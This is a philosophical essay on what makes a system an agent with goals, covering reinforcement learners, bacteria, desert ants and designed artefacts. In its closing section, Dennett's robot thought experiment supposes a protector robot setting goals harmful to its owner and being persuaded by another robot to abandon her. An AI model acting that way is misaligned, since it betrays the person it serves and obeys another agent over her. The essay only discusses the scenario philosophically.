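Suppose a player in a hallway can open a door, which earns nothing, and then pick up treasure in the room behind it, which earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. In the first game, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value stays at zero. The error for picking up the treasure is 10, so the value of that action rises to 5. In the second game, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. Opening the door gains value because it leads to the treasure, even though it earns no points itself.

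If the hallway has a coin that earns 1 point and ends the game, the value of taking it can't rise above 1, however often the program does so. The program therefore already assigns the door a higher value. Someone could train a network like AlexNet to open the door by labelling that as the correct response. But the network would learn this because of the label, and its learning process wouldn't carry credit back from the treasure to the door.

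### Bandits, planners and a mimic

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a program has to find out which of several slot-machine levers pays best on average. It learns from rewards, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. Butlin therefore says that programs for solving such problems are generally not agents.

This verdict casts doubt on whether Dretske's bird is acting when it pecks. If pecking at a red pellet brings food straight away, the bird could learn to peck much as the program learns which lever to pull. For Butlin, whether a behavior is an action depends on the process that actually produced it, so it doesn't help that birds can no doubt learn longer sequences too. He could reply that the bird's learning process is sensitive to later effects even when there are none to exploit. But then a program that played the slot machines by Q-learning would also be acting,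 while a simpler program that made exactly the same choices would not.

Planners raise a problem for the view that an agent must have learned. A planner works out the best policy from a model, supplied by its programmer, of where each action leads and what reward each state brings. Butlin says it isn't an agent because it hasn't learned. R-Max fills in tables of the same information by exploring its environment, then looks several steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. Butlin counts a system that does this as an agent. But suppose the two systems end up with the same information and choose the same route by the same calculation. Both choose each step for what it leads to, which AlexNet couldn't do. Only the learning requirement, which Dennett questioned, separates them.

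Another method that Butlin accepts, *Monte Carlo control*, makes the requirement harder to defend. The program plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action in each state. It doesn't need to represent where an action leads, because the total already reflects that. Natural selection similarly responds to how many offspring an animal leaves over its whole life, including any that result from the delayed effects of its behaviour, without any record of how those effects came about. If Monte Carlo control is sensitive to instrumental value, then the process that produced the young toad's turn towards its prey seems to be too. Butlin's introduction allows for goals that come from "learning or selection of a particular kind", but his definition of an agent mentions only learning.

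Engineers often stop a program's learning once it performs well enough. Kenton and colleagues would say the fixed policy is no longer an agent on its own, since it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. On Butlin's view, it is still an agent because the right kind of process explains its outputs, while a new program that hasn't learned anything becomes an agent only gradually. He seems to be right about fixed policies. If an illness left a woman unable to learn anything new, she would still be acting when she made tea in her usual way.

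Butlin's verdict on mimics is harder to accept. Engineers could record what a frozen program does in every state and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin denies that this network is an agent. Its training only compared its outputs with the recorded ones, and would have gone the same way if the recorded moves had achieved nothing. The effects of the moves matter only because they explain what is in the recording. (For a similar reason, he denies that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent.) But the two systems would now behave the same way in every state, and neither would still be learning. If only the original is an agent, history alone must make the difference. Philosophers test that assumption with Swampman, a replica of a person that comes together by chance, and Butlin agrees with those who say such a replica would not at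 first be an agent.

### Goals from feedback

Butlin uses the same histories to explain goals. Following Shea, he holds that learning can give rise to functions as selection does, so AlexNet's connections have the function of producing the effects for which training preserved them. To have a goal, a system must also store information about how its inputs relate to later feedback, and use this information to change itself in ways that tend to bring more reward over an episode. We can then say that the game-playing program opens the door because doing so tends to lead to more reward. Butlin argues that the goal belongs to the whole program because the whole program interacts with its environment over the episode by producing a sequence of outputs.

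This is a better reason for attributing goals to whole systems than Millikan or Papineau gives. A heart contributes to an animal's success, but it doesn't learn from rewards over a series of beats. Still, parts of a system could pass the test. If the controller for a robot's hand learned by reinforcement which movements produce a firm grip, it would have a goal of its own, whether or not the robot had any.

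It also isn't obvious what a system's goal is, even if it has one. Butlin says that actions contribute to greater reward, and in a computer game the reward is the score. But the bird's learning promoted eating pellets, tasting something good and having a certain brain signal, all at once. Its goal could be any of these, just as the frog's signal could represent food or something small, dark and moving. Butlin's account concerns the standard by which a system's actions succeed or fail, and he doesn't claim that the bird has any of these goals in mind. He accepts that people also use "goal" in other senses.

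### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin distinguishes this minimal agency from the more demanding capacity to act for reasons, which he argues reinforcement learners can have if they use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions. Suppose that the treasure in the game becomes worthless, and that a Q-learner and a program with a model both learn this from several games started inside the room. Back in the hallway, the program with a model predicts that the door now leads to nothing worth having, so it takes the coin. The Q-learner has lowered the value of picking up the treasure but not the value of opening the door, so it opens the door again. Only the program with a model represents the fact that used to count in favour of opening the door, that there was something valuable behind it.

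*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability, making counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, as the essential property of agents. This criterion would exclude the Q-learner, which stores only how good its actions are. It would apparently include the planner that Butlin excludes, since the planner can work out what would happen if it took another route.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks that the ability Butlin describes isn't enough for acting for reasons. Motor systems in the brain may also calculate the outcomes of possible movements, using representations that a person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. These calculations would not be the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it can combine its beliefs flexibly with different motives, adjust them to new evidence, and reflect on its reasons as reasons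 and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether all of these abilities are necessary. If they are, a dog that runs to the kitchen because it believes there is food there is probably not acting for a reason.

### Agency by degrees

Dung treats acting for reasons as only one of five dimensions of agency. He calls this dimension "intentionality", by which he means something close to acting intentionally rather than aboutness.

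| Dimension | What it involves | Dung's examples of a minimal degree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Preferring some states to others and acting on these preferences | All living things; a chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting one's own behaviour, and learning about the world | All animals; a game-playing reinforcement learner |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's mediation | All animals; goal-directed robots |
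| Planning | A learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and planning over long periods | Intelligent animals, such as scrub jays; reinforcement learners |
| "Intentionality" | Acting for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

One system is more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither of two systems meets this condition. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores very low on efficacy but far above a simple robot on acting for reasons. Dung accepts that such a person's agency is diminished. He sees these varied profiles as an advantage of his account, because simply classifying systems as "agent" or "not an agent" would hide most of the differences between animals, people and machines.

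The account does include a threshold, however, because Dung thinks that the other dimensions presuppose at least minimal goal-directedness. Following Dennett, he says that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. He says that a pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't continually seek out or maintain any state. But he also says that we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. If that is enough for a goal, it is hard to see why AlexNet, Butlin's example of a learner that isn't an agent, doesn't have the goal of labelling pictures correctly.

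Dung counts every living thing as minimally goal-directed, so even the scarlet gilia is an agent to some degree. He requires only that its behaviour follow the right pattern, not that it have representations or have learned anything, so such an agent might have no states about the world. If it had intentionality from some other source, it would be a counterexample to the claim that only users of stored information are agents with intentionality. Otherwise, the claim doesn't apply to it. The claim fits better with Dung's planning dimension, where even the lowest degree requires a system to have learned that one thing leads to another.

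## Which organisms qualify?

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* stores information about its surroundings for a few seconds and uses it to find food. If using stored information to pursue goals is enough for a system to have states about the world, then *E. coli* seems to have them. Some philosophers welcome this result, while others take it as a reason to reject teleosemantics.

### How a bacterium remembers

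*E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell "tumbles", which changes its direction but barely moves it. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an undisturbed cell runs for about a second at a time and tumbles for about a tenth of a second. The cell can't steer towards food, but it gets there by running for longer when it is heading the right way.

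To do this, it needs to detect whether the concentration of food is rising. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* credits Howard Berg and his colleagues, among others, with showing that *E. coli* compares concentrations over time. A larger organism might instead compare the concentrations at its front and back.

In the 1980s Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured how far back this comparison goes. They attached cells to glass by a flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell's body and they could see which way it turned. Then they released very short pulses of an attractant, a chemical that *E. coli* swims towards. For about a second after a pulse, the motor was more likely than usual to turn counterclockwise, and for the next three seconds it was less likely. They concluded that a cell compares the past second with the three seconds before it.

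Suppose the concentration was 10, 11 and 12 units in those three earlier seconds and 13 in the past second. The earlier average is 11, so the difference is +2 and the cell tends to keep running. If the concentration stayed at 13, or at 1,300, the difference is zero and the cell tumbles at its usual rate.

*Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* models such a comparison mathematically. If *c*(*t* − *s*) is the concentration the cell met *s* seconds ago, the rate at which it starts to tumble is

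α(t) = α₀ − (K/τ) ∫₀^∞ (1 − s/τ) e^(−s/τ) c(t − s) ds,

as long as this is not negative. Here α₀ is the usual rate, K is the cell's sensitivity and τ sets the length of its memory. Concentrations from less than τ seconds ago make tumbling less likely, and older ones make it more likely. If the concentration is constant, the two effects cancel. If it rises steadily by *g* units a second, the rate falls by Kgτ, so a longer memory produces a stronger response. But a very long memory would be little use, because random collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. Older information would then concern a direction in which the cell was no longer swimming.

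The cell stores this information in its receptors. It adapts to a new concentration by adding methyl groups to the receptors or removing them (Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues, 2010, *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli*). Attractant changes the receptors' activity almost at once, but methylation takes longer to bring it back to normal, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration the cell met a little earlier. The cell also keeps this record when it tumbles. Experiments don't support the common assumption that tumbling resets the memory (Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri, 2011, *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember*).

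An experimenter can exploit the comparison by raising the concentration everywhere at once. The cells then make longer runs, although no direction is better than any other. Their internal signal is true if it represents only that the concentration has risen, but false if it represents that conditions are better ahead. The same choice between interpretations arose for the magnetic bacteria.

### How an ant finds its way home

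Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* store information for longer. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports that they search for food up to 1,200 metres from the nest on featureless saltpans and then return by a direct route. They do this by *path integration*, combining the direction and length of each part of the journey into a "home vector", which gives the direction and distance to the nest. For example, after an ant walks 40 metres north and 30 metres east, its home vector is 50 metres long and points roughly southwest.

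Experimenters can test this by catching an ant at a feeding place and releasing it somewhere else. Suppose they move our ant 20 metres east. It will run 50 metres in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeding place, ending 20 metres east of the nest, and then start searching. *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant* (Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf, 2020) describes the spiralling search that ants make when they miss the entrance. The ant can't be following a scent or a view of the nest, since those would have corrected its course. It relies on a stored record that became false when the experimenters moved the ant.

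By changing the length of ants' legs, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf (2006) found out how ants measure distance. They let ants walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and shortened other ants' legs to stumps. They then put the ants in a parallel channel with no nest and recorded where the ants began to search for it.

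| Legs on the way back | Distance at which ants searched, legs altered at the feeder | Distance at which ants searched, legs altered before the whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.2 m | – |
| Stilts | 15.3 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants that walked both ways on altered legs searched at about the right distance, so they seem to have been counting steps or doing something equivalent. *Walking on inclines* regards the experiment as proof. The paper also rules out other ways of measuring distance. For example, ants can't be judging distance by the energy they use, because carrying a heavy load home doesn't make their estimates less accurate.

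The ants on stilts made an error even though their step counter was working. After 10 metres they had taken only about two thirds of the steps they needed, so their home vector still placed the nest more than 3 metres ahead. On Millikan's theory, the vector represents distance, because it helps ants get home only if it matches the distance to the nest, and so the ants were wrong. If the vector instead represented a number of steps, as one could argue, they would have been right about how many remained.

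Besides counting steps, ants measure distance by the movement of the ground across their field of view, according to *Two distance memories in desert ants*. The paper treats the two measures as having separate memories and describes how they interact as "enigmatic". If the ant combines the measures into one estimate, it is more natural to say that the estimate represents distance, since steps and visual movement both indicate distance. Otherwise, there may be no single state that represents how far away the nest is.

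### Does calling it representation explain anything?

Tyler Burge argues that teleosemantics attributes representations to far too many systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that we should attribute representations to a system only if doing so helps to give a distinctively psychological explanation. Teleosemantic theories attribute them to bacteria and plants, where Burge thinks they explain nothing. For instance, we can use the equation above to predict when *E. coli* will tumble without asking whether anything in the cell is true or false.

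The same problem arises inside larger organisms. In Peter Schulte's example, the brain releases the hormone vasopressin when the blood becomes too concentrated, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. Selection has shaped both the kidneys and the part of the brain that releases the hormone. On Millikan's theory, the hormone should therefore represent that the blood is too concentrated, but a purely chemical explanation of what the kidneys do seems complete.

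Plants also have internal states that correspond to conditions elsewhere or in the future. In 1729 Jean-Jacques de Mairan reported that a mimosa kept in the dark still opened its leaves during the day. Pridmore argues in *Circadian clocks signal future states of affairs* that, on theories like Millikan's, the chemical states of internal clocks like the mimosa's signal future events, often sunrise and sunset. These clocks adjust to the seasons, and in most organisms they regulate several activities. If a mimosa opens its leaves in a dark cupboard, we could say that its clock has misrepresented the sun as being up, but Burge would say that the clock was only running normally in unusual surroundings.

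Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, accepts that very simple organisms have representations. He thinks Burge's argument assumes that a functional explanation competes with a representational one. But we can say that a puddle froze because its molecules slowed down and also that it froze because it got colder, since getting colder consists in the molecules' slowing down. Similarly, if representing something consists in having certain functions, explaining the kidneys' behaviour by those functions doesn't show that the hormone represents nothing. The functional explanation counts against teleosemantics only if we already assume that representation is something more than having those functions.

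Artiga's reply shows that the two explanations are compatible, but it doesn't show that the one that mentions representation is worth giving. For comparison, we talk about temperature because it lets us describe what puddles, ovens and stars have in common. Schulte likewise argues, in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), that Artiga has answered the wrong argument and has not met the real explanatory challenge.

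Artiga's best example of an explanatory benefit concerns Argentine ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest. They seem to identify the dead by smell, because living ants produce chemicals that hide the smell of death. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90 percent of the pupae to the refuse pile. Kim Sterelny would deny that these workers represent their nestmates as dead, since a single kind of chemical cue sets off the behaviour. He contrasts them with piping plovers, shorebirds that put on a distracting display when a predator approaches. Predators can look very different from different distances and angles, so we explain the display better by mentioning the predator than by listing everything the bird might see.

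Artiga replies that other ants, bees and termites may find their dead by other chemicals or by touch. If we describe only the cue, we miss that all these species are removing dead nestmates. He adds that human infants seem to have an innate sensitivity to spider-like shapes. If representations couldn't depend on such fixed cues, we would have to deny that this is an innate representation of spiders.

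The comparison between species is a good reason to mention dead ants when we explain why the behaviour evolved, but a weaker reason to say that a particular worker represents a pupa as dead. The worker carried the pupa away because it smelled like a dead ant, and saying that she mistook it for one adds little. Artiga could accept this, since he doesn't think that citing a representation must always be the best explanation. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* also defends representations in animals with rigid responses, but examines when the information helps explain what they do and when it is merely present.

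Artiga's view doesn't imply that representations are everywhere. Tree rings, for instance, don't represent a tree's age on Millikan's theory, because no part of the tree has the function of using them. Artiga also suggests excluding saliva, even though glands produce it and the digestive system uses it. Saliva helps digest food, whereas a food call helps chicks only because there is food for them to find. He is willing to count hormones as representations, though, and points out that biologists already describe them as signals.

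### Three narrower tests

Shea's requirement of robust outcomes excludes some simple responses. A flower that closes only when it gets cold fails, because it responds to only one type of input. If it also closes when the light fades, it barely passes. *E. coli* meets the requirement more clearly, since it detects several attractants and repellents and reaches favourable places from many starting points. If it seems odd that adding a light sensor should give a flower states about the world, Shea can treat the flower as a borderline case, because his conditions pick out a cluster of features that tend to occur together.

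Schulte takes his requirement from Burge, who thinks representation begins with *perceptual constancy*. A sensory system has constancy if it can track a feature of the world, such as an object's size, while stimulation of the sense organ varies. Ewert's toads have constancy for the size of their prey. *E. coli* can detect a rise in concentration against many different backgrounds, but this seems to be adaptation rather than constancy, because the cell registers only changes at its own surface.

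Desert ants probably have directional constancy, since they can find their direction from the position of the sun, the pattern of polarised light, colour differences across the sky or a steady wind. Their step counter doesn't show constancy on its own, because ants put on stilts misjudge the distance home. But Schulte allows a creature with sensory representations to have other kinds of representation too, so the home vector could still count as one.

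This requirement may not exclude plants. In *Mindless accuracy*, Morgan (2018) argues that Burge's theory has the same problem Burge finds in others, because plants also have states that can be accurate or inaccurate without deriving this from anything else. If Morgan is right, teleosemantics may still apply to things without minds even after Burge's idea is added.

Patrick Butlin thinks constancy isn't necessary. A honeybee that smells a familiar flower in the hive may fly to where those flowers grow, even if its scent receptors are very simple. He looks for an *active consumer*, in which one process produces the behaviour and a distinct process coordinates it with conditions in the world. The bee can fly without smelling the flower, and the smell affects when and where it flies. By contrast, when a silk tree opens its leaves, a chemical opens channels in the cells at the base of each leaf,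 and water flowing in moves the leaf. Opening the channels is part of the process that produces the movement, so no distinct process coordinates it.

This test is harder to apply to *E. coli*. The receptors control a protein that binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. Since the binding site is part of the motor, the protein seems to act like the chemical in the silk tree, and so fails the test. But the methyl groups affect the receptors, which are separate from the motors. The methyl groups could pass if the behaviour in question is the whole cell's tumbling, but they probably fail if it is only the receptors' activity.

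The table applies the four views to the cases. Not all of the verdicts are ones that the philosophers themselves have given.

| Requirement | *E. coli* | Flower that closes in cold or dim light | Desert ant | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer and consumer shaped by selection (Artiga) | Passes | Passes, if one part signals to another | Passes | Passes |
| Robust outcomes (Shea) | Passes | Barely passes | Passes | Passes |
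| Perceptual constancy (Schulte) | Fails | Probably fails | Probably passes | Passes, if it sees as toads do |
| Active consumer (Butlin) | Depends on which behaviour we consider | Probably fails | Passes | Probably passes |

### What the disagreement turns on

Further experiments on *E. coli* probably wouldn't settle whether it qualifies, since both sides can accept the same account of how it swims. They disagree about what we need representations to explain. Artiga wants to explain how evolved signals help organisms succeed, and bacteria have such signals. Burge wants psychological explanations, and he thinks a signal that merely triggers the right response doesn't call for one. Butlin's requirement concerns how an organism coordinates its behaviour with the world, and we could know how it produces the behaviour without having answered that question.

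The choice affects whether using stored information to pursue goals is sufficient for intentionality. *E. coli* stores information and uses it to reach food. If the bacterium has no states about the world, anyone who thinks such use is sufficient must show either that reaching food isn't one of its goals or that it doesn't "use" information in the relevant sense. Butlin's requirement could be used to define "use" more strictly, but it would have to specify which behaviour counts.

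Longer storage wouldn't solve the problem. A frog can snap at a fly it sees without remembering where any fly was a moment ago, yet its signal passes more of these tests than the bacterium's four-second memory. The desert ant has the strongest claim to represent something using stored information, because it acts on a record of a place it can't currently detect. But the four requirements don't include having learned to respond to that record as it does, which Dretske would require before counting the ant's run home as an action.

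## Does serving an outside purpose give a system goals?

A heat-seeking missile uses feedback to follow an aircraft, but the air force that fires it wants the aircraft destroyed, and would use a gun if a gun worked better. Likewise, a thermostat's owner wants a warm room and uses the thermostat to get one. Many philosophers conclude that such devices have no goals and that people use them to pursue their own.

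Making a device more sophisticated doesn't obviously give it goals of its own. A missile could store maps, predict how pilots dodge and choose between routes, and each improvement would make it a more useful weapon. If it falls into the sea, the air force is worse off, but the missile isn't. On this view, anyone whose theory attributes a goal to the missile has mistaken someone else's goal for the missile's.

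### Serving a purpose and having one

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguished outer from inner purposiveness. A thing has outer purposiveness if it is useful to something else. The sand left behind by a retreating sea, for example, is useful to pine trees. A thing has inner purposiveness if its parts exist for the sake of one another and produce one another. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. A watch lacks inner purposiveness because its wheels move one another but don't make one another, and it can't replace a missing part. Its cause is a watchmaker outside it, who works from a plan.

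Kant thought that we have to judge organisms as having purposes in order to study them, but that doing so doesn't tell us how nature produces them. He didn't claim to know that trees really have purposes, so his view doesn't fully support the claim that trees, unlike missiles, really have them. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* discusses a more recent approach that keeps his contrast but treats inner purposiveness as something living systems produce through ordinary causes.

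The philosopher Hans Jonas used a similar contrast to criticize cybernetics in 1952, arguing that a torpedo can serve a purpose without having one. Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, reconstructs his argument. If a human pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. If she is replaced by a regulator that connects the torpedo's sensors to its rudder, the regulator has no purpose of its own, because it is only a mechanical part. Jonas thought the purpose could not suddenly pass to the torpedo as a whole either.

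That last step is weak. A cat wants a mouse although none of its nerve cells does, so a whole can have a purpose that its parts lack. Jonas therefore has to distinguish the cat from the torpedo in another way, and he argues that only the cat has needs. A living thing is partly independent of its surroundings but has to keep drawing on them to stay alive, so what happens to it matters to it. Jonas thinks feedback may be necessary for this kind of purpose but is never sufficient. He also held that we recognise need in other living things only because we are alive ourselves, which would make it hard to tell whether an unfamiliar machine had needs. Sachs agrees with Jonas about cybernetics but thinks the biology of organisation can explain the kind of purpose that Jonas thought science couldn't.

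Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, makes the contrast without appealing to experience. He argues that organisms are intrinsically purposive because they act on their own behalf, while machines are extrinsically purposive because they serve their makers or users. He borrows an example from Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart has the function of pumping blood because this is good for the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner work, which is good for its owner. The air conditioner therefore has a function, as its parts do, but the elephant itself has none.

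Nicholson has an answer to Rosenblueth and Wiener, who held that if a mechanical dog behaves like a living one, we must attribute the same kind of purposiveness to both. In the eighteenth century the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that ate grain and later excreted, and physiologists took it seriously as evidence about digestion. After his death, people who examined the duck found that the grain had nothing to do with the excrement, which someone had loaded into the tail beforehand. Similar behaviour can have very different causes, so Nicholson looks at how a system is organised. A thermostat still exists when someone switches it off. An elephant has to keep breathing, digesting and repairing itself, or it ceases to exist. (Dried seeds can survive for years while doing almost nothing, so the contrast isn't perfectly sharp.)

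Nicholson's objection to the thermostat concerns whose interests it serves, and a system's origin doesn't settle that. If biologists built a cell from scratch and it then produced and maintained itself, it would act on its own behalf like any other cell.

Fourie (2025) makes a similar point in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, where he compares advanced AI systems to a bed. Wood has no tendency to become something to sleep on, so that end comes from the carpenter and the sleeper. An AI system's ends likewise come from its design, training and deployment, even if it modifies itself within the limits these set. He adds that people may impose different ends on the hardware, the trained model and the service that uses the model, and that these ends can conflict. On his account, such a system may serve several purposes, none of which need be a goal of the system itself.

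### Searle's stronger claim

Jonas and Nicholson grant that organisms have purposes of their own, but the philosopher John Searle denied that functions exist in nature independently of observers. This view is related to his better-known argument about computers, the Chinese Room, which he published in 1980.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the book to look up which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are so good that the people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too only follows rules about the shapes of symbols. The symbols are about something only because people outside use them to ask and answer questions, so any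 intentionality the computer has is derived from theirs.

Teleosemanticists can agree with much of this. They don't think that rules for manipulating symbols by shape are enough to give the symbols content, and Searle describes no use for the symbols except the uses that people outside the room have for them.

Searle said that we discover that hearts pump blood, but that calling this their function assumes that survival is worth having. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, he argued, the function of hearts would be to thump. Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how mental states can be about things. If Searle is right, those functions already depend on observers with mental states.

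The example is not convincing. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, and this would still be true if everyone came to worship thumping. A selected-effect function depends on such facts about the past, not on what anyone values. Searle could answer that these facts are only causes and effects, and that it takes an observer to say that a heart *ought* to pump. But teleosemanticists don't claim that it ought to. They need only a standard that a present heart can fail to meet, and the history of hearts supplies one. Searle's claim is much more plausible for the thermostat, because designers and owners decided what it is for.

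### Do design functions count?

Teleosemanticists therefore have to decide whether design functions can give a signal content. If they can, a thermostat's signal would have content, because engineers designed the sensor that produces it and the switch that acts on it to work together. The signal would represent whether the room is too cold, and would misrepresent the room if a lamp were warming the sensor. The thermostat would also have a goal, since its activity as a whole is for keeping the room at the chosen temperature. But what counts as success, and so as error, would depend on what its designers and owner had in mind.

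As with the laboratory frog, this isn't circular as long as we can first explain the designers' minds in terms of natural selection or learning. But thermostats and missiles now seem to be agents with intentionality, contrary to the objection.

If design functions instead don't count, a newly built missile has no states about anything, however sophisticated it is. Neither does a frog that engineers have just assembled, even if it is exactly like a wild one. Designed systems would need some other source of functions, such as learning, selection or, on Nicholson's view, their own self-maintenance.

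A function that comes from selection can still depend on the purposes of designers and customers. Manufacturers keep making a model of thermostat because earlier ones kept rooms comfortable and customers bought more of them. Keeping rooms comfortable therefore seems to be the model's selected-effect function as well as its design function, but the selection worked through what customers wanted. A theory that excludes design functions to avoid appealing to minds may also need a rule for which kinds of selection to exclude.

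The main teleosemanticists take different positions. Millikan holds that a new tool derives a function from its maker's intention, and that tools people keep copying because of what they do also have functions from that history. She doesn't regard derived functions as second-rate, since she thinks a person's wish to climb Everest backwards also gets its function by derivation.

Under Shea's full definition, intentional design can take the place of natural selection, learning or survival, but the outcome must also be robust. An ordinary thermostat may not meet this requirement because it responds to only one type of input. A missile that hits its target from many directions and in many conditions could meet it.

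Dretske was the strictest of the three. He called functions that people assign "tainted" because they bring in those people's purposes and beliefs. In the 1980s he told Dennett that we could, in principle, build an artefact that later acquired original intentionality by learning, but not one that had it when it was made. He later took the stricter view that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible.

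### Modest goals, learned goals

Someone could accept that the thermostat has a very modest kind of goal. It does seem to have a standard of success different from its owner's. Suppose she wants to sleep comfortably but sets it to 28 degrees by mistake. The thermostat succeeds by that standard if it keeps the room at 28, even though she wakes up sweating.

This doesn't show that the thermostat's goal is independent of people. A pen also works perfectly when someone misspells a word with it. Unlike the pen, the thermostat uses information, but the makers of both decided what counts as working. We can still define "goal" consistently so that the room temperature is the thermostat's goal. The claim that users of information are agents is then true of thermostats, but few people who wondered whether a machine could be an agent had this kind of agency in mind.

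Dretske instead denies that the thermostat has a goal, because it never learned to connect cold with the heater. A self-adjusting thermostat, like the one that tries its switch both ways each morning, does learn the connection, by checking which setting brings the room closer to 20 degrees. But its owner chose the 20 degrees, and its makers decided that getting closer to that number would count as success. If the worry about the simple thermostat was that it only serves its owner's purpose, the same worry applies to this one.

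A system can also act on its own behalf without having learned to. Soon after a cuckoo hatches, it tries to roll any other eggs out of the nest, and it has had no chance to learn why this is useful. Dretske would say the chick isn't acting for a reason. Dennett thinks there is a reason for what the chick does, whether or not the chick grasps it. In either case, the chick isn't serving anyone else's purpose, except perhaps in the sense that every organism serves its genes. Whether a system learned its behaviour is therefore a separate question from whose purpose the behaviour serves.

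Fodor raised a further difficulty for Dretske. If a state can misrepresent only after learning has fixed its function, there must be a time when learning stops and mistakes become possible, and Fodor questioned whether anything marks that time. An artefact that kept learning throughout its life would have no obvious moment when its own purposes replaced its maker's.

### Can a derived goal be intrinsic?

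A comment on the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests another reply by pointing out that the distinction between original and intrinsic intentionality can also apply to purposes. The missile's purpose isn't original, because it came from the air force. But that doesn't mean the purpose depends on what anyone thinks now. The engineered frog can likewise hunt after its engineers have died.

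For many artefacts, though, purposes do seem to depend on what people currently want. In an example of Dennett's, a soft-drink machine in the United States has a device for accepting quarters, and the device makes a mistake when it accepts a worthless metal disc. Someone then ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were struck from the same stock as US quarters, so the device can't tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picks the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the device is right to accept those and wrong to accept US quarters, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

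We could insist that the original design permanently fixes the machine's purpose, which would make that purpose independent of its present users. But then the machine makes a mistake every time a Panamanian customer buys a drink, which is odd to say, since it is doing exactly what everyone there wants. Or we could let the franchise decide the machine's purpose, in which case that purpose isn't intrinsic.

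Even if the original design settled what the machine is for, that wouldn't make the purpose the machine's own. A thermostat on an abandoned island might still be for keeping a room at 20 degrees, because its engineers intended that, even with no one left to interpret it. Its purpose would then be intrinsic, in that it wouldn't depend on interpreters. Jonas would still say that the thermostat serves a purpose without having one, so independence from interpreters isn't what he was asking for. The reply does show that the fact that a goal came from outside doesn't prove it isn't really there.

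### A robot that has to last until 2401

Dennett argued that anyone who denies that artefacts have goals must also deny that humans have them. Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can only do so by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. Even in a well-chosen place, the capsule might be in the way of a future motorway, so she puts it inside a giant robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger. If other people have had the same idea, her robot will have to compete with theirs and perhaps form alliances with them.

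If a woman builds a robot to protect her while she is asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It may set itself secondary goals that take a century to achieve, and some of them may be bad for her. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting her. Yet according to Searle, Fodor and others, the robot never really plans or decides anything, and its intentionality derives entirely from her purpose in building it.

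Dennett then points out that, according to Richard Dawkins, human beings are survival machines for their genes. Our bodies and brains exist because they helped genes to survive, just as the robot exists to help the woman survive. If the robot has only derived intentionality because of its origin, so do we. Dennett accepts this conclusion. In *Postscript, 1994* he recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines as too radical, since the biology behind it wasn't controversial. But one can accept the biology and still deny that our intentionality is derived.

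An obvious answer is that the woman had a plan for the robot, while genes have no plans and so no intentionality from which ours could derive. Dennett agrees that natural selection represents nothing, although he still describes it as the source of our intentionality. This answer saves the original intentionality of human beings, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks goals. An identical robot could have descended from a long line of self-copying machines, with no designer. It is hard to believe that this robot would make plans while hers only seemed to, just because she built hers for a purpose.

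Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, answers Dennett differently. If an engineer designs a corkscrew to open bottles, her design is enough to explain why that corkscrew has that function. Selection, however, acted on the hearts of my ancestors, so it explains the function of my heart only if mine is the same type of thing. If hearts are the same type because they all have the function of pumping, the explanation is circular. Shape can't define the type, because hearts vary between species and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent can't define it either, because an eagle's wing shares its descent with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, yet the two are different types. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, Nanay argues, because we would have to know a trait's function to know how far back to go. He concludes that selection doesn't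 fix our functions as a programmer fixes a computer's.

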